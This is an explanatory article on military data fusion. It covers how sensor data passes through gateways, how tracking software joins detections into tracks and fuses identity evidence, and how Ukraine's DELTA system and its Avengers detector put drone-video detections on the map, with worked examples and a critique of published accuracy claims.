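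NGC2 applies the idea to a whole army. AFCEA's *Army Officials Propelling NGC2 Development Forward* quotes Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, whose organisation supplies sensors and intelligence systems, on how data moves through it. Sensor data enters the data layer, and applications draw on it to show commanders friendly and enemy forces together. After a commander decides to strike, the network carries the order to a weapon, and sensors then feed the results back into the data layer. *Fusing Intel and EW Data into the Army's Data Centric NGC2 Architecture* (Nesaw, 2024) describes software that shows commanders which sensors they can use and what each can do.

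Systems that use a shared layer can still interpret the same data differently. Butler complained in 2005 that XML, the text format Cursor on Target uses, had made it so easy to invent message types that the Defense Department had tens of thousands of incompatible ones. Nesaw says the Army expects to use several interface standards while it builds prototypes, so some translation will still be needed.

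The shared layer also separates the people who produce data from those who use it. A drone team that sends a message to one artillery cell knows whom to call if the reported tank turns out to be a tractor. If the team publishes to a shared layer, it may never learn who used the detection. It can publish a correction under the same identifier, but the correction won't reach an officer who has already copied the coordinates into a fire plan.

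### What gateways lose

A gateway translates messages from one format to another. Curtiss-Wright's *HUNTR TDL Hub and Network Translator* (2025), a data sheet for one such product, lists Link 16, Link 22, Link 11, Cursor on Target and others, and says users need "almost no expertise". An article in Military Embedded Systems promoting the same gateway says the Link 16 standard is now more than 10,000 pages long, with very rigid rules and complicated interactions between messages. Developers can build the gateway to handle this complexity for users, but users then can't easily tell what it changed.

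Gateways can lose accuracy when two formats have different scales. The Air Land Sea Application Center's manual describes older US warships whose displays couldn't use Link 16 messages directly, and newer ones that could display the full messages. On the older ships, a processor translated the messages into the formats of earlier links, losing the extra content and better accuracy. The earlier links rated track quality only from 0 to 7, and the top value was defined separately for each type of platform, so a receiver could see a 7 without knowing how many metres it meant.

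Even two numbers in metres may not mean the same thing. Haivision, which makes video encoders, fills the "ce" field in Cursor on Target from a video estimate called CE90, the radius that should contain the true point 90 percent of the time. Butler's field uses a lower, one-sigma standard (about 68 percent) and includes the size of the object. If location errors are normally distributed and equal in every direction, the 90 percent radius is about 1.4 times the 68 percent one. Copying a CE90 value unchanged into Butler's field therefore makes the location look less certain than it is, and copying in the other direction makes it look too precise.

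Haivision also fills the height field from the elevation at the centre of the frame. Gremsy's documentation for its camera equipment gives the same video field as elevation above mean sea level. Cursor on Target uses height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, and the two heights can differ by tens of metres. The gateway has to convert the value, but a developer may not realise this because both fields are in metres.

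Provenance, the record of where data came from and how it changed, is even easier to lose. On the older warships, operators couldn't see which link had originally carried a message. Cursor on Target messages can include "flow tags" that record which systems handled a message and when, but the tags are optional, and other formats may have no place for them. Kristan and colleagues' router could delete or overwrite fields before forwarding a message.

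In one of their examples, the router sends a target to an approval system if that system's flow tag is missing, and forwards it to a military unit if the tag is present. If a gateway dropped the tags, the router would send approved targets back for approval. The rule also treats the tag as proof of approval, although the tag records only that the message passed through the system. Rejected targets could therefore reach the unit too, unless the approval system holds them back.

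Requests can also lose meaning. *Intelligent tactical gateway system*, a patent, concerns soldiers on the ground who guide aircraft to targets over one link while the pilots use another. It notes that ordinary translation ignores differences in what each link can ask for and report. A gateway can therefore translate a request correctly and still deliver it to a system that cannot answer it.

### Too many updates to retype

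The main argument for feeding machine data directly into the operating picture is that there is too much of it for people to handle. bowoftheseus says Pentagon planners increasingly talk about fielding tens or even hundreds of thousands of autonomous systems.

Mönch's *Provides interoperability between VMF & other communications standards* reports that a gateway project by Systematic and the Australian Army handled 15,000 objects in its first tests and later 25,000. If each of 25,000 objects changed position once a minute, the map would need about 417 updates a second. Entering them by hand at 20 seconds each would take more than 8,000 typists working at once.

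Robotic vehicles add a similar burden. In a 2019 test in Michigan, US Army engineers linked semi-autonomous vehicles to an existing command system so that soldiers could see manned and unmanned vehicles on one screen. *Army connects mission command, robotics for enhanced battlefield situational awareness* (Lafontaine, 2020) quotes an engineer on the project who wanted to spare soldiers from constantly operating and monitoring a robot.

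Like bowoftheseus, many of the people who make this case have something to sell. Systematic sells command software, and Curtiss-Wright and Northrop Grumman sell gateways. Chaney and Nesaw speak for Army programmes that need funding. Their interest is a reason to check what the arithmetic covers, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

Automation suits position reports very well. Nobody should have to retype the coordinates of a friendly truck that already measures its own position. Detections of the enemy are different, because a headquarters doesn't need every one. If 500 drones each find something worth reporting every ten minutes, they send 50 reports a minute, which about 17 people could handle at 20 seconds per report. That is a lot of staff for a brigade, but far fewer than 8,000. If software fills in the coordinates, those people can spend their 20 seconds looking at the picture.

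## How separate detections are joined into one track

A drone that films an armoured vehicle for five minutes and reports it every ten seconds sends 30 messages about it. An officer looking at the map wants to see one vehicle, with a position, a direction and ideally the correct label. Tracking software therefore has to group the detections by object, often using little more than positions and times. The identifiers in the messages help only partly, because a second drone uses its own and the first drone's software may give the vehicle a new one when it comes out from behind a barn.

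### The tracking loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the usual method, a loop that runs whenever new detections arrive. The software first predicts where each tracked object should be by now. For each track, it then rules out detections that are implausibly far from the prediction (gating). It matches the remaining detections to tracks (association) and corrects each track with its matched detection (update). Detections that fit no track may start new ones, and the software deletes a track that has gone too long without a detection.

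*State Estimation* (2026) traces the methods for tracking several objects at once to radar work and notes that they also suit video surveillance and vehicles in traffic.

### Predicting and correcting a position

The standard tool for the prediction and the update is the Kalman filter. In one dimension it needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

Suppose the armoured vehicle is driving along a road, so its position is a single number, its distance from a bridge. The last estimate had a standard deviation of 45 metres, so about 68 percent of such estimates are within 45 metres of the true position. The filter assumes the vehicle keeps its speed, but its speed estimate may be wrong by about 3 metres per second. After 30 seconds that adds an error of 90 metres, and the two errors combine to √(45² + 90²), or about 100 metres.

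The prediction is that the vehicle is now 1,000 metres from the bridge. A drone then reports it at 1,100 metres, with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The filter calculates:

gain = 100² / (100² + 50²) = 0.8

new position = 1,000 + 0.8 × (1,100 − 1,000) = 1,080 metres

new standard deviation = √((1 − 0.8) × 100²) ≈ 45 metres

The gain is the fraction of the distance from the prediction to the detection that the filter moves the estimate. Here the detection is more accurate than the prediction, so the estimate moves most of the way towards it. If the detection had a standard deviation of 200 metres, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 1,020 metres. In both cases the estimate is more accurate than the prediction or the detection alone.

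The filter can't check the error estimates it receives. If the drone's message gives an error of 50 metres and the real error is 300, the gain is still 0.8 and the new track still shows an error of 45 metres. So it mattered that many of Butler's developers didn't know how accurate their systems were.

The prediction also relies on a model of how things move. Gammelli and colleagues suggest starting with constant velocity and adding turns only if the prediction errors show they are needed. If a driver brakes hard or turns into a wood, the vehicle's velocity changes, and the next detection may be far from the predicted position.

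### Which detections are close enough

A fixed limit, such as 200 metres, would be too generous for a track that is accurate to 5 metres and too strict for one that has had no update for a minute. Gating therefore uses a distance scaled by uncertainty:

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

Here z is the detected position, ẑ is the predicted position, and S is the sum of their covariances. A covariance describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they are correlated. If the errors are the same in every direction, d² is the squared ground distance between the two positions divided by the sum of their variances.

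In two dimensions, d² is below 9.21 for 99 percent of correct detections, provided that the errors follow a normal distribution and the software estimates their sizes correctly. If the errors have standard deviations of 100 metres for the prediction and 50 metres for the detection, the gate is a circle with a radius of √(9.21 × 12,500), or about 340 metres. The software would then keep a detection 250 metres from the prediction as a candidate and exclude one 400 metres away.

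The gate grows when detections stop. If the vehicle in the example went unseen for 60 seconds instead of 30, the radius would be about 580 metres and the area nearly three times as large. The system can therefore assign a nearby object's detections to the lost track.

When the errors differ by direction, the gate is an ellipse. An ellipse suits the long, narrow area of uncertainty that results from a drone's shallow camera angle, but only if the message describes that area rather than a circle.

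### Two vehicles at a crossroads

When two vehicles are close together, gating may not show which detection belongs to which vehicle. Suppose a truck and an armoured vehicle are crossing the same junction. Along a line across the junction, the software predicts the truck at 0 metres and the armoured vehicle at 40 metres. The standard deviation is 40 metres for each prediction and 30 metres for each detection. Two detections arrive, at 15 and 35 metres, and each is well inside both vehicles' gates.

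Nearest-neighbour association, in its common global form, adds up d² for each possible pairing and chooses the one with the lowest total. Assigning the detection at 15 metres to the truck and the one at 35 metres to the armoured vehicle gives a total of 0.10, while the reverse gives 0.74. The software therefore updates both tracks using the first pairing, as if it were certain. But the likelihood of a pairing is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so if the sensor saw both vehicles and nothing else, the rejected pairing still has a 42 percent chance of being right. If it is right, the track labelled "truck" may start to follow the armoured vehicle.

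Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) accounts for the doubt about which detection belongs to which track by using both detections to update each track, weighted 58 to 42. In effect, the truck gets a blended detection at about 23 metres and the armoured vehicle gets one at about 27. The method also increases the uncertainty of both tracks, because the detections are in different positions. But blending pulls the tracks together, leaving them 16 metres apart after the update, compared with 27 under nearest neighbour.

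Detections from two vehicles are hard to tell apart for only a moment when the vehicles cross, but at every update when they drive side by side, and their tracks can then merge. Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023) analyse this effect, which they call coalescence, in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*.

Multiple-hypothesis tracking postpones the choice. It keeps both pairings as separate histories, at 58 and 42 percent, and waits for more detections. If the next ones are four times as likely under the 42 percent history, that history rises to about 74 percent and the software switches to it. JPDA can't do this because it has already blended the two possibilities. Keeping separate histories takes more computation, however. Two pairings at each of ten successive moments make 1,024 histories, so the software has to discard unlikely ones early, and it may discard the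 true one. The map can also show only one history clearly at a time, so two vehicles' labels may suddenly swap some seconds after the vehicles have passed each other.

Kropfreiter and colleagues also describe the opposite of coalescence, in which multiple-hypothesis tracking pushes the tracks of close neighbours apart. In an extreme case, where two vehicles stand almost on the same spot and each detection has an error of 50 metres, the detections will on average be 56 metres apart along any one line. A method that always gives the left-hand detection to the left-hand track will therefore draw the vehicles about that far apart. A newer method, belief propagation, passes probabilities back and forth between tracks and detections. In four simulated scenarios, it avoided this repulsion and greatly reduced the merging.

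In *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity*, Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri (2026) compared one-to-one assignment with joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) on simulated laser scans of two small drones. When the drones repeatedly crossed within 3 metres of each other, one-to-one assignment swapped their identities 10 to 12 times in 1,708 frames, depending on the detector's settings, and JPDA swapped them 5 to 7 times. When the drones stayed more than 5 metres apart, neither method swapped them. Across the four scenarios, one-to-one assignment averaged 4.4 swaps and JPDA averaged 1.6, a reduction of 64 percent.

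The team ran this part in simulation because satellite positioning can't reliably show which drone is which when they are within 2 metres of each other. Distances of a few metres matter here only because the scanner is precise. With a location error of 50 metres, two trucks on the same street are as hard to tell apart as the crossing drones were.

When positions alone don't show which detection belongs to which track, appearance can help. If a camera clearly shows one truck and one armoured vehicle, the software can penalise a pairing that contradicts the image. Appearance doesn't help to distinguish two identical trucks.

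### Starting and ending a track

If every stray detection started a track, the map would fill with objects that don't exist. A common rule is to confirm a track only after a certain number of detections in a certain number of attempts, such as three in five. If random false detections appear near the same spot 10 percent of the time, they will pass this test less than 1 percent of the time. A real vehicle that the sensor detects 70 percent of the time will pass it about 84 percent of the time. But a tank that the drone detects only twice as it crosses a gap between two woods will never appear on the map.

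Ending a track involves a similar choice. To bridge short gaps in detection, the software can let the track coast, which means moving it along its predicted path with growing uncertainty. If coasting ends too early, the vehicle gets a new track number when it is detected again. If it ends too late, the map shows a vehicle that nobody has seen for some time.

*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulated following a drone with mobile-phone signals and found that coasting through gaps in detection raised the share of the flight with a track from 54 to 88 percent. But one flight still received three identifiers, so an operator reading only the track numbers would count three drones.

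Adding a sensor with a different view can also close gaps. In a simulation in *AirSimAG* (2026), a drone and a ground robot followed the same target, and the robot kept the track when a bridge hid the target from the drone. The result is encouraging, but the target wasn't trying to hide from both.

### What the object is

Position is only half of a track. The software also combines evidence on identity, often with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

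new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence would appear if the object were hostile, divided by how often it would appear if the object were friendly. Suppose an aircraft is initially equally likely to be hostile or friendly. A classifier labels 80 percent of hostile aircraft as hostile, but also 20 percent of friendly ones. One "hostile" label therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 50 to 80 percent. A second "hostile" label from an independent sensor of the same quality raises it to 94 percent.

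IFF replies can be weighed in the same way. Suppose 80 percent of friendly aircraft answer correctly, and so does one hostile aircraft in a thousand. A correct reply then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is friendly rather than hostile by 800, while silence multiplies the odds that it is hostile by only about 5. Even a factor of 5 is too high if the calculation leaves out airliners, which can't answer a military code.

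The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the object's true identity. *Multistatic-Radar RCS-Signature Recognition of Aerial Vehicles* (2024), which combines drone classifications from several radars in this way, identifies this as its key assumption. Successive frames from one camera badly violate this assumption. If a classifier mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle because of the mud on it, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next frame. Multiplying ten such frames, each with a ratio of 4, counts one mistake ten times and makes the odds more than a million to one in favour of the armoured vehicle. If a soldier then looks at the object and reports a tractor, with a ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of the tractor, the wrong label can still survive, because the odds remain about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the armoured vehicle.

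It is worse if the probability of one identity reaches exactly 100 percent, because the others are then at zero, and multiplying zero by new evidence still gives zero. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* works through a similar case with Dempster's rule, an alternative to Bayes' rule that also lets a sensor assign belief to "either A or B". Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so once all the belief is on one identity, later observations of the other change nothing. The paper describes this as very dangerous in defence and proposes rules that do respond to those observations.

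Conflicting evidence can also produce absurd results. Suppose a radar gives 99 percent for a tank and 1 percent for a truck, while a camera gives 99 percent for a tractor and 1 percent for a truck. Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them gives "truck" 100 percent, though both sensors rated it very unlikely, because it is the only option with a nonzero probability from each. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) discusses an older remedy, Yager's rule, which moves the conflicting belief to "unknown", but objects that this doesn't help anyone decide. The objection is fair if a classifier constantly returns "unknown", but that result is surely better than a confident "truck" when the sensors contradict each other.

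NATO has a standard procedure for combining identity evidence, *STANAG 4162*. The 2009 edition, since replaced, has a chapter on fusion options for sources that depend on each other. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe a prototype they built on a draft of the standard. The prototype combines local and remote data, recommends an identity, and provides an explanation on request. With that explanation, an operator can see when ten pieces of evidence all came from one camera and discount them.

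A track's identity also depends on which sensor results are assigned to it. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a process in which a yes-or-no decision attaches results from many sensors to a track before the software converts them into probabilities. If the match was 60 to 40, that decision discards the uncertainty, and the track gets the full weight of evidence that may belong to a neighbouring track.

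### One report counted twice

Suppose a drone reports a vehicle with an error of 50 metres, and the report reaches brigade directly and again through battalion. If the software treats the copies as two independent reports, it averages them and calculates an error of 50/√2, or about 35 metres. Both copies come from the same observation, so the real error is still 50 metres. The human reporting chain has the same problem when one scout's guess reaches battalion by two routes.

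Headquarters on a network can repeat the mistake many times. If two of them start with the same estimate, with a calculated error of 50 metres, and each keeps adding the other's version as if it were new, the calculated error falls to about 9 metres after five exchanges.

Because the track's stated error is too small, the gate is too narrow. A new detection with a 50-metre error must be within about 154 metres of the track to be joined to it, whereas the correct track error would allow about 215 metres. A detection of the same object 200 metres away is therefore rejected and starts a duplicate track.

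If the copies kept the original identifier, software could drop one of them, but gateways can lose it. Even without exact copies, estimates may share errors. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which deals with a team of drones over the sea, lists shared starting estimates, overlapping observations, common models of movement and relayed information as causes.

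The paper's safeguard is covariance intersection, which combines two estimates without assuming that they are independent. In one dimension, with variances P₁ and P₂:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

The software chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes the resulting uncertainty smallest. If two estimates each have an uncertainty of 50 metres, the result is also 50 metres, whatever the weight. That is correct if the estimates are copies, but if they are independent, the uncertainty should fall to 35 metres, and the method misses this improvement. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes this gap to not knowing how the errors are related, and treats it as a reason to measure the relationship.

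Covariance intersection loses less precision when the sensors complement each other. Suppose one drone locates a vehicle to within 20 metres north to south but only 200 metres east to west, and another, looking from the side, has the opposite errors. Covariance intersection locates the vehicle to within about 28 metres in both directions. Assuming the drones' errors are independent would give 20 metres, but the combined position is still far better overall than either drone could provide alone.

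Gammelli and colleagues describe a more exact option, in which each station sends only the information it has added since a starting estimate that all of them share. The combined result then matches what one centre would have calculated from all the raw measurements. Every station must keep track of the same starting estimate, which is harder when the radio network is jammed. Covariance intersection needs less coordination, but it guards only against unknown correlations between errors. If a drone reports an error of 50 metres but is actually off by 300 metres, the method will not detect the discrepancy.

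### How tracks go wrong

Duplicate tracks appear when a detection of a known object falls outside the gate. The cause may be a wrong location, a slow clock, an understated error or a sharp turn. They also appear when two systems track the same object and nobody matches the results. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a report for the US services, says that time lags on the network can make this worse.

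Merging is the opposite error to duplication, because two vehicles appear as one track. It can result from the blending in JPDA, from a sensor that can't separate two nearby vehicles, or from clean-up software that wrongly treats two real vehicles as duplicates. A wider gate prevents some duplicates but causes some mergers, so no single setting suits both an empty plain and a crowded road.

A swap of identities is harder to notice than either, because the map still shows the right number of vehicles in roughly the right places and only the labels are wrong. The task force warned that swaps can happen when objects are close together relative to the sensors' resolution. A track's history stays with its number, so after a swap, an IFF reply from five minutes ago may be attributed to the wrong aircraft. Tracking errors of this sort have played a part in shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

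Ghost tracks don't correspond to any real object. Some are coasting tracks whose vehicle has gone. Others come from false detections that recur in the same place, which the three-in-five rule doesn't stop. In Khosravi and colleagues' real flights, one permissive setting produced 124 true detections and 45 false ones. The false ones came from groups of pedestrians and from building edges, which are present in every frame. Direction finders also create ghosts, because they locate emitters where bearing lines cross. If two stations each measure the direction to the same five radio emitters, the lines cross at 25 points, 20 of which have no emitter.

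Misaligned sensors can cause most of these failures at once. If a radar's north reference is off by one degree, it places every aircraft 20 kilometres away about 350 metres to one side. Averaging a hundred detections can cut a random error from 50 metres to 5, but the track will still be about 350 metres off. A second, well-aligned radar then produces a duplicate track for each aircraft or pulls the fused track back and forth. Clock errors have the same effect, because a one-second error misplaces an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second by 250 metres.

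Gammelli and colleagues explain that software can estimate the misalignment along with the positions. It needs a reference for comparison, ideally a friendly aircraft that both radars can detect and that reports its own position.

### Measuring the quality of a picture

The SIAP System Engineering Task Force defined its own measures because the US services had many overlapping ones, some of which had never been precisely quantified. Its measures apply to aircraft, but most would also work for vehicles.

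Suppose ten aircraft are in the area and a headquarters holds 12 tracks. Eleven of the tracks belong to nine of the aircraft, and one does not correspond to any real object. Of the nine tracked aircraft, six have correct labels, one has a wrong label, one has no label, and one has two tracks with contradictory labels.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft with at least one track, divided by all aircraft | 9/10 = 90% |
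| Clarity: ambiguity | Tracks that belong to an aircraft, divided by tracked aircraft | 11/9 = 1.2 |
| Clarity: spurious tracks | Tracks that belong to nothing, divided by all tracks | 1/12 = 8% |
| Identity completeness | Tracked aircraft with any label, divided by tracked aircraft | 8/9 = 89% |
| Identity correctness | Tracked aircraft with only correct labels, divided by tracked aircraft | 6/9 = 67% |
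| Identity ambiguity | Tracked aircraft with contradictory labels, divided by tracked aircraft | 1/9 = 11% |

Continuity has two measures. One is the rate at which an aircraft's track number changes. An aircraft that has four numbers in 20 minutes has changed number three times, or 0.15 times a minute. The other compares the longest period under one number with the aircraft's whole time in the area. Accuracy is the root mean square of the errors in position and speed, which gives large errors extra weight. If three tracks are off by 10, 10 and 100 metres, the result is about 58 metres.

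Another measure, commonality, is the share of tracks that every participant holds with the same number, position and identity. Its tolerances can be wide. The default for altitude was 20,000 feet either way, so two headquarters could hold a common track with heights 6 kilometres apart, even if only one of them showed the aircraft near the ground.

These measures are still useful because a single overall score can hide identity swaps. In Khosravi and colleagues' crossing scenario, one-to-one assignment scored slightly higher than JPDA on a popular overall measure, 0.629 against 0.605, despite making nearly twice as many swaps. The measure adds swaps to missed and false detections, so a dozen swaps barely change the score when there are hundreds of misses. For an air-defence crew, one swap between a friendly and a hostile aircraft could matter more than all the misses.

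Broken tracks can improve a tracker's score. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) found that its measures of continuity and accuracy used whichever fragment was closest to the drone at each moment, so a drone with five poor, short tracks could look well covered. The tracker also took its track numbers from a small fixed pool, so the count of different track numbers stopped rising when the pool ran out. The paper recommends judging a tracker by the one identity that a user would receive.

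Coverage figures also need care, because a track can continue while the camera detects nothing. *A Heterogeneous UAV UGV Methodology for Aerial Tracking of Mini Autonomous Cars* (2026) separates the share of time in which the camera detects a vehicle from the share in which a track exists. The difference is the share of time in which the map shows only a prediction.

All of these tests depend on knowing where the objects really were. A simulation provides this exactly. It is harder to establish in a live exercise. The task force points out that a track matching no participant may be a ghost or an airliner that nobody instrumented. In combat, a headquarters doesn't know the enemy's true positions, so it can count its tracks but can't calculate how complete its picture is. It can compare its picture with a neighbour's, or watch for track numbers that keep changing. Agreement between two headquarters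 is weak evidence, though, if both pictures came from the same drone.

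## How objects seen in drone video reach the map in Ukraine's DELTA

In DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, software looks for objects in drone video, but a person normally decides whether they go on the map. The system began as a shared digital map that Ukrainian volunteers built after 2014. The targets their drones found had often gone by the time a chain of radio calls reached the artillery. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) write in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, that the army clung to paper maps for years. DELTA had 50 users on the eve of the 2022 invasion and now has more than 200,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war*.

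### From a live feed to a symbol

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor, spent six months with the American command that supports Ukraine's forces and described the process for the Modern War Institute at West Point in August 2026. Vezha, DELTA's video module, first gathers live feeds from many drone crews. Nobody can watch them all, so an operator filters them by unit and area and might display thirty, including some from neighbouring units. Avengers, the defence ministry's detection software, checks the connected feeds in the background, mainly for vehicles and other equipment. When it detects a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside that feed.

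The operator classifies the object from the video as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps as a "howitzer" or only as a "car" whose side is unknown. The operator then publishes it to a DELTA layer, a set of map objects that authorised users can open on a phone, tablet or computer. Nearby crews see the object immediately.

Méheut and Konovalova watched a version of this process that involved more typing. Coloured frames on the video marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and objects that could be either in orange. A red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a treeline. A duty officer logged his coordinates, which put a diamond on the map that every unit in the area could see, and three attack drones took off within minutes. The first one missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

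The orange frames are a good idea because they show uncertainty that a single label would hide. But other units see that uncertainty only if the officer enters the object as unknown.

### What is behind the symbol

Andreasen thinks the most valuable part of DELTA is the record attached to each symbol. The record can hold an image or video, the object's classification, which side it belongs to (if known), the location and time, the source, earlier observations, the current status, and the name or handle of the person or crew that reported the object.

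The handle identifies the sender, which a basic Cursor on Target message does not do. A strike crew that sees a vehicle on the map can ask the reporting crew over secure chat whether the vehicle is still moving.

Other people then add to the same record instead of filing separate reports. An electronic warfare team may recognise a radio emitter that a video analyst can't, or a second crew may find the same howitzer a day later in another wood. This saves work, but somebody has to judge whether it is the same howitzer. This is the association problem from tracking, except that people make the match. If they are wrong, the record combines the histories of two different howitzers.

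A Ukrainian officer showed Méheut and Konovalova such a history. When he clicked on a howitzer, a tab listed when it was first seen, how many times it had been attacked and by which units. The next unit can then avoid wasting drones on a wreck. *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes another tool, Target Hub, which shows the targets units are already dealing with.

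### The American path, and who saw what

In the US Army, as Andreasen describes it, a sensor's report goes up to an intelligence section, which validates it. A headquarters sets its priority, and another cell assigns a weapon and sends the order down. The drone crew watches its video on its own control station and may give the staff the grid reference by voice or chat and send them a screenshot. Someone enters the target in the command-post system, someone develops it in an intelligence system, and someone types it into AFATDS, the artillery system. If a step takes place on a classified network, the result may not get back to the crew that found the target.

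Each program may work well, but soldiers have to copy data from one to the next, which carries the same risk of a wrong digit as relaying a spot report.

Military Times' *Trump says Ukraine lacks leverage his own officials say otherwise* (2026) quotes US Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll telling the Senate that DELTA integrates "every single drone" and that the Army's systems don't. "Every single drone" is too strong, since Andreasen says some Ukrainian drones detect objects without being connected to DELTA.

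A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that it once took at least 20 minutes from a report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds, and now takes three to five. This is one officer's comparison of past and present in Ukraine, not of DELTA and American software. Crews, weapons and tactics have also changed in that time.

Andreasen says he saw parts of the Ukrainian process himself, so his scene with the thirty feeds may be a composite. He also reviewed footage in which software had drawn boxes and labels on the drone operator's display. His performance figures for Avengers, however, come from the ministry.

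Andreasen's most striking evidence is an exercise in Germany in which, he writes, a platoon-sized Ukrainian element stopped a US armoured brigade "in its tracks". He gives no date, score or source, and doesn't say whether he was there. Even if his account is accurate, there is no way to separate the effect of the software from that of the Ukrainians' experienced crews, electronic warfare specialists and permission to strike without asking a distant headquarters. He calls the lesson organisational, though he also urges the Army to license DELTA now.

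A 2025 exercise in Estonia has the same weakness as evidence for the software. CEPA, a US think tank, says ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought DELTA with them and that, in simulation, the drone forces eliminated two battalions in a day. A better test would have the same crews use DELTA one week and the American systems the next.

### The case for Maven

Andreasen considers Palantir's Maven Smart System the closest American equivalent to DELTA. It combines and analyses large datasets and helps staffs find targets. In his experience, though, it hasn't given frontline crews an intuitive shared workspace like DELTA's.

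That may be the wrong test for a higher headquarters. A corps staff has to combine satellite images, intercepted signals and reports from a wide area, and it can work from a building with a good connection. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a Ukrainian technology NGO, told CEPA that Palantir has "great visualization tools" but that DELTA is better at collecting data. She said units mostly use Palantir's software at command centres with strong internet, whereas DELTA can work offline. She was talking about Palantir's tools in general, and her praise for them is more believable because she clearly prefers DELTA. On her account, the two do different jobs, and an army could reasonably want both.

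Systems other than DELTA can also speed things up. DE&S, the British defence ministry's procurement agency, says a targeting system the British Army tried in Estonia cut some decisions from hours to minutes. DE&S helped to deliver the system, so it is not a neutral source.

### Seventy percent of what?

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in a 2025 announcement, *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, that the Avengers software can identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds.

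Later accounts use the 70 percent figure for different measurements. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Delta AI becomes a digital weapon* says "recognition accuracy reaches 70%". Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*, which the ministry wrote, says Avengers can "recognize and classify" 70 percent. By August 2026, the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gave the figure as 70 percent of "all enemy targets". If Avengers finds a howitzer but labels it a truck, it has detected the howitzer but misclassified it. Finding 70 percent of all targets, including infantry, would be much more impressive than finding 70 percent of vehicles, but someone may have just reused the number.

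It is also unclear how the ministry counted the targets that Avengers missed. If people labelled the test footage, a tank that both they and the software overlooked isn't in the total, and the true share is below 70 percent. The share also depends on whether the ministry counted vehicles or frames, since detecting a vehicle once in a minute of video is much easier than detecting it in every frame. The 2.2 seconds can't include the time a person takes to notice the alert, study the video and publish the object.

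The most important figure missing from these statements is the false-alarm rate, or how often Avengers mistakenly flags a bush, a barn or a burnt-out car. An independent assessment of DELTA, including Vezha and Avengers, found no deviations from more than 160 requirements. However, *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling* shows that these requirements concerned information security, not detection accuracy.

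Counts of detections don't help much. In 2024 the ministry said in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that the software was detecting 12,000 items of enemy equipment a week. At that rate it would detect more than 600,000 a year, far more vehicles than Russia could have at the front, so the total must include many repeat sightings, false alarms or both.

### Why most alerts could be wrong

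If Avengers examined 10,000 scenes and 100 of them contained an enemy vehicle, it would flag 70 of the vehicles and miss 30 at the ministry's 70 percent detection rate. If it also raised a false alarm in 2 percent of the other 9,900 scenes, it would produce 198 false alerts. Of the 268 alerts in total, 70 would be correct, or about one in four. The scene counts and the false alarm rate are assumptions, not ministry figures.

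In general, if p is the share of scenes with a vehicle, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on the two numbers that the ministry hasn't given.

| Assumptions | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vehicles, 2% false alarms | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| 100 vehicles, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 10 | 88% |
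| 1,000 vehicles, 2% false alarms | 700 | 180 | 80% |

The same software could therefore be reliable over a road full of Russian armour and mostly wrong over empty fields.

A published false-alarm rate is useful only if its definition is clear. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. If this means that 1.6 percent of alerts are false, an air-defence crew can believe nearly all of them. But most alerts could be false if it means that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds trigger one, because the microphones pick up so many cars and birds.

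### What the reviewer adds

If a person reviewed the alerts before they reached the map, accepting 95 percent of the real vehicles and 5 percent of the false alarms, about 66 real vehicles and 10 false alarms would appear on the map. The share of correct symbols would rise from 26 percent to 87 percent. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the 268 alerts would take about an hour and a half, while looking at all 10,000 scenes would take more than 55 hours.

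But reviewing alerts won't catch the 30 vehicles that never triggered one. Unless someone keeps watching the video in which the software flags nothing, those vehicles will stay off the map until another sensor detects them.

If a rushed reviewer accepts 40 percent of the false alarms instead of 5 percent, fewer than half of the published symbols are correct, even though a person approved every one.

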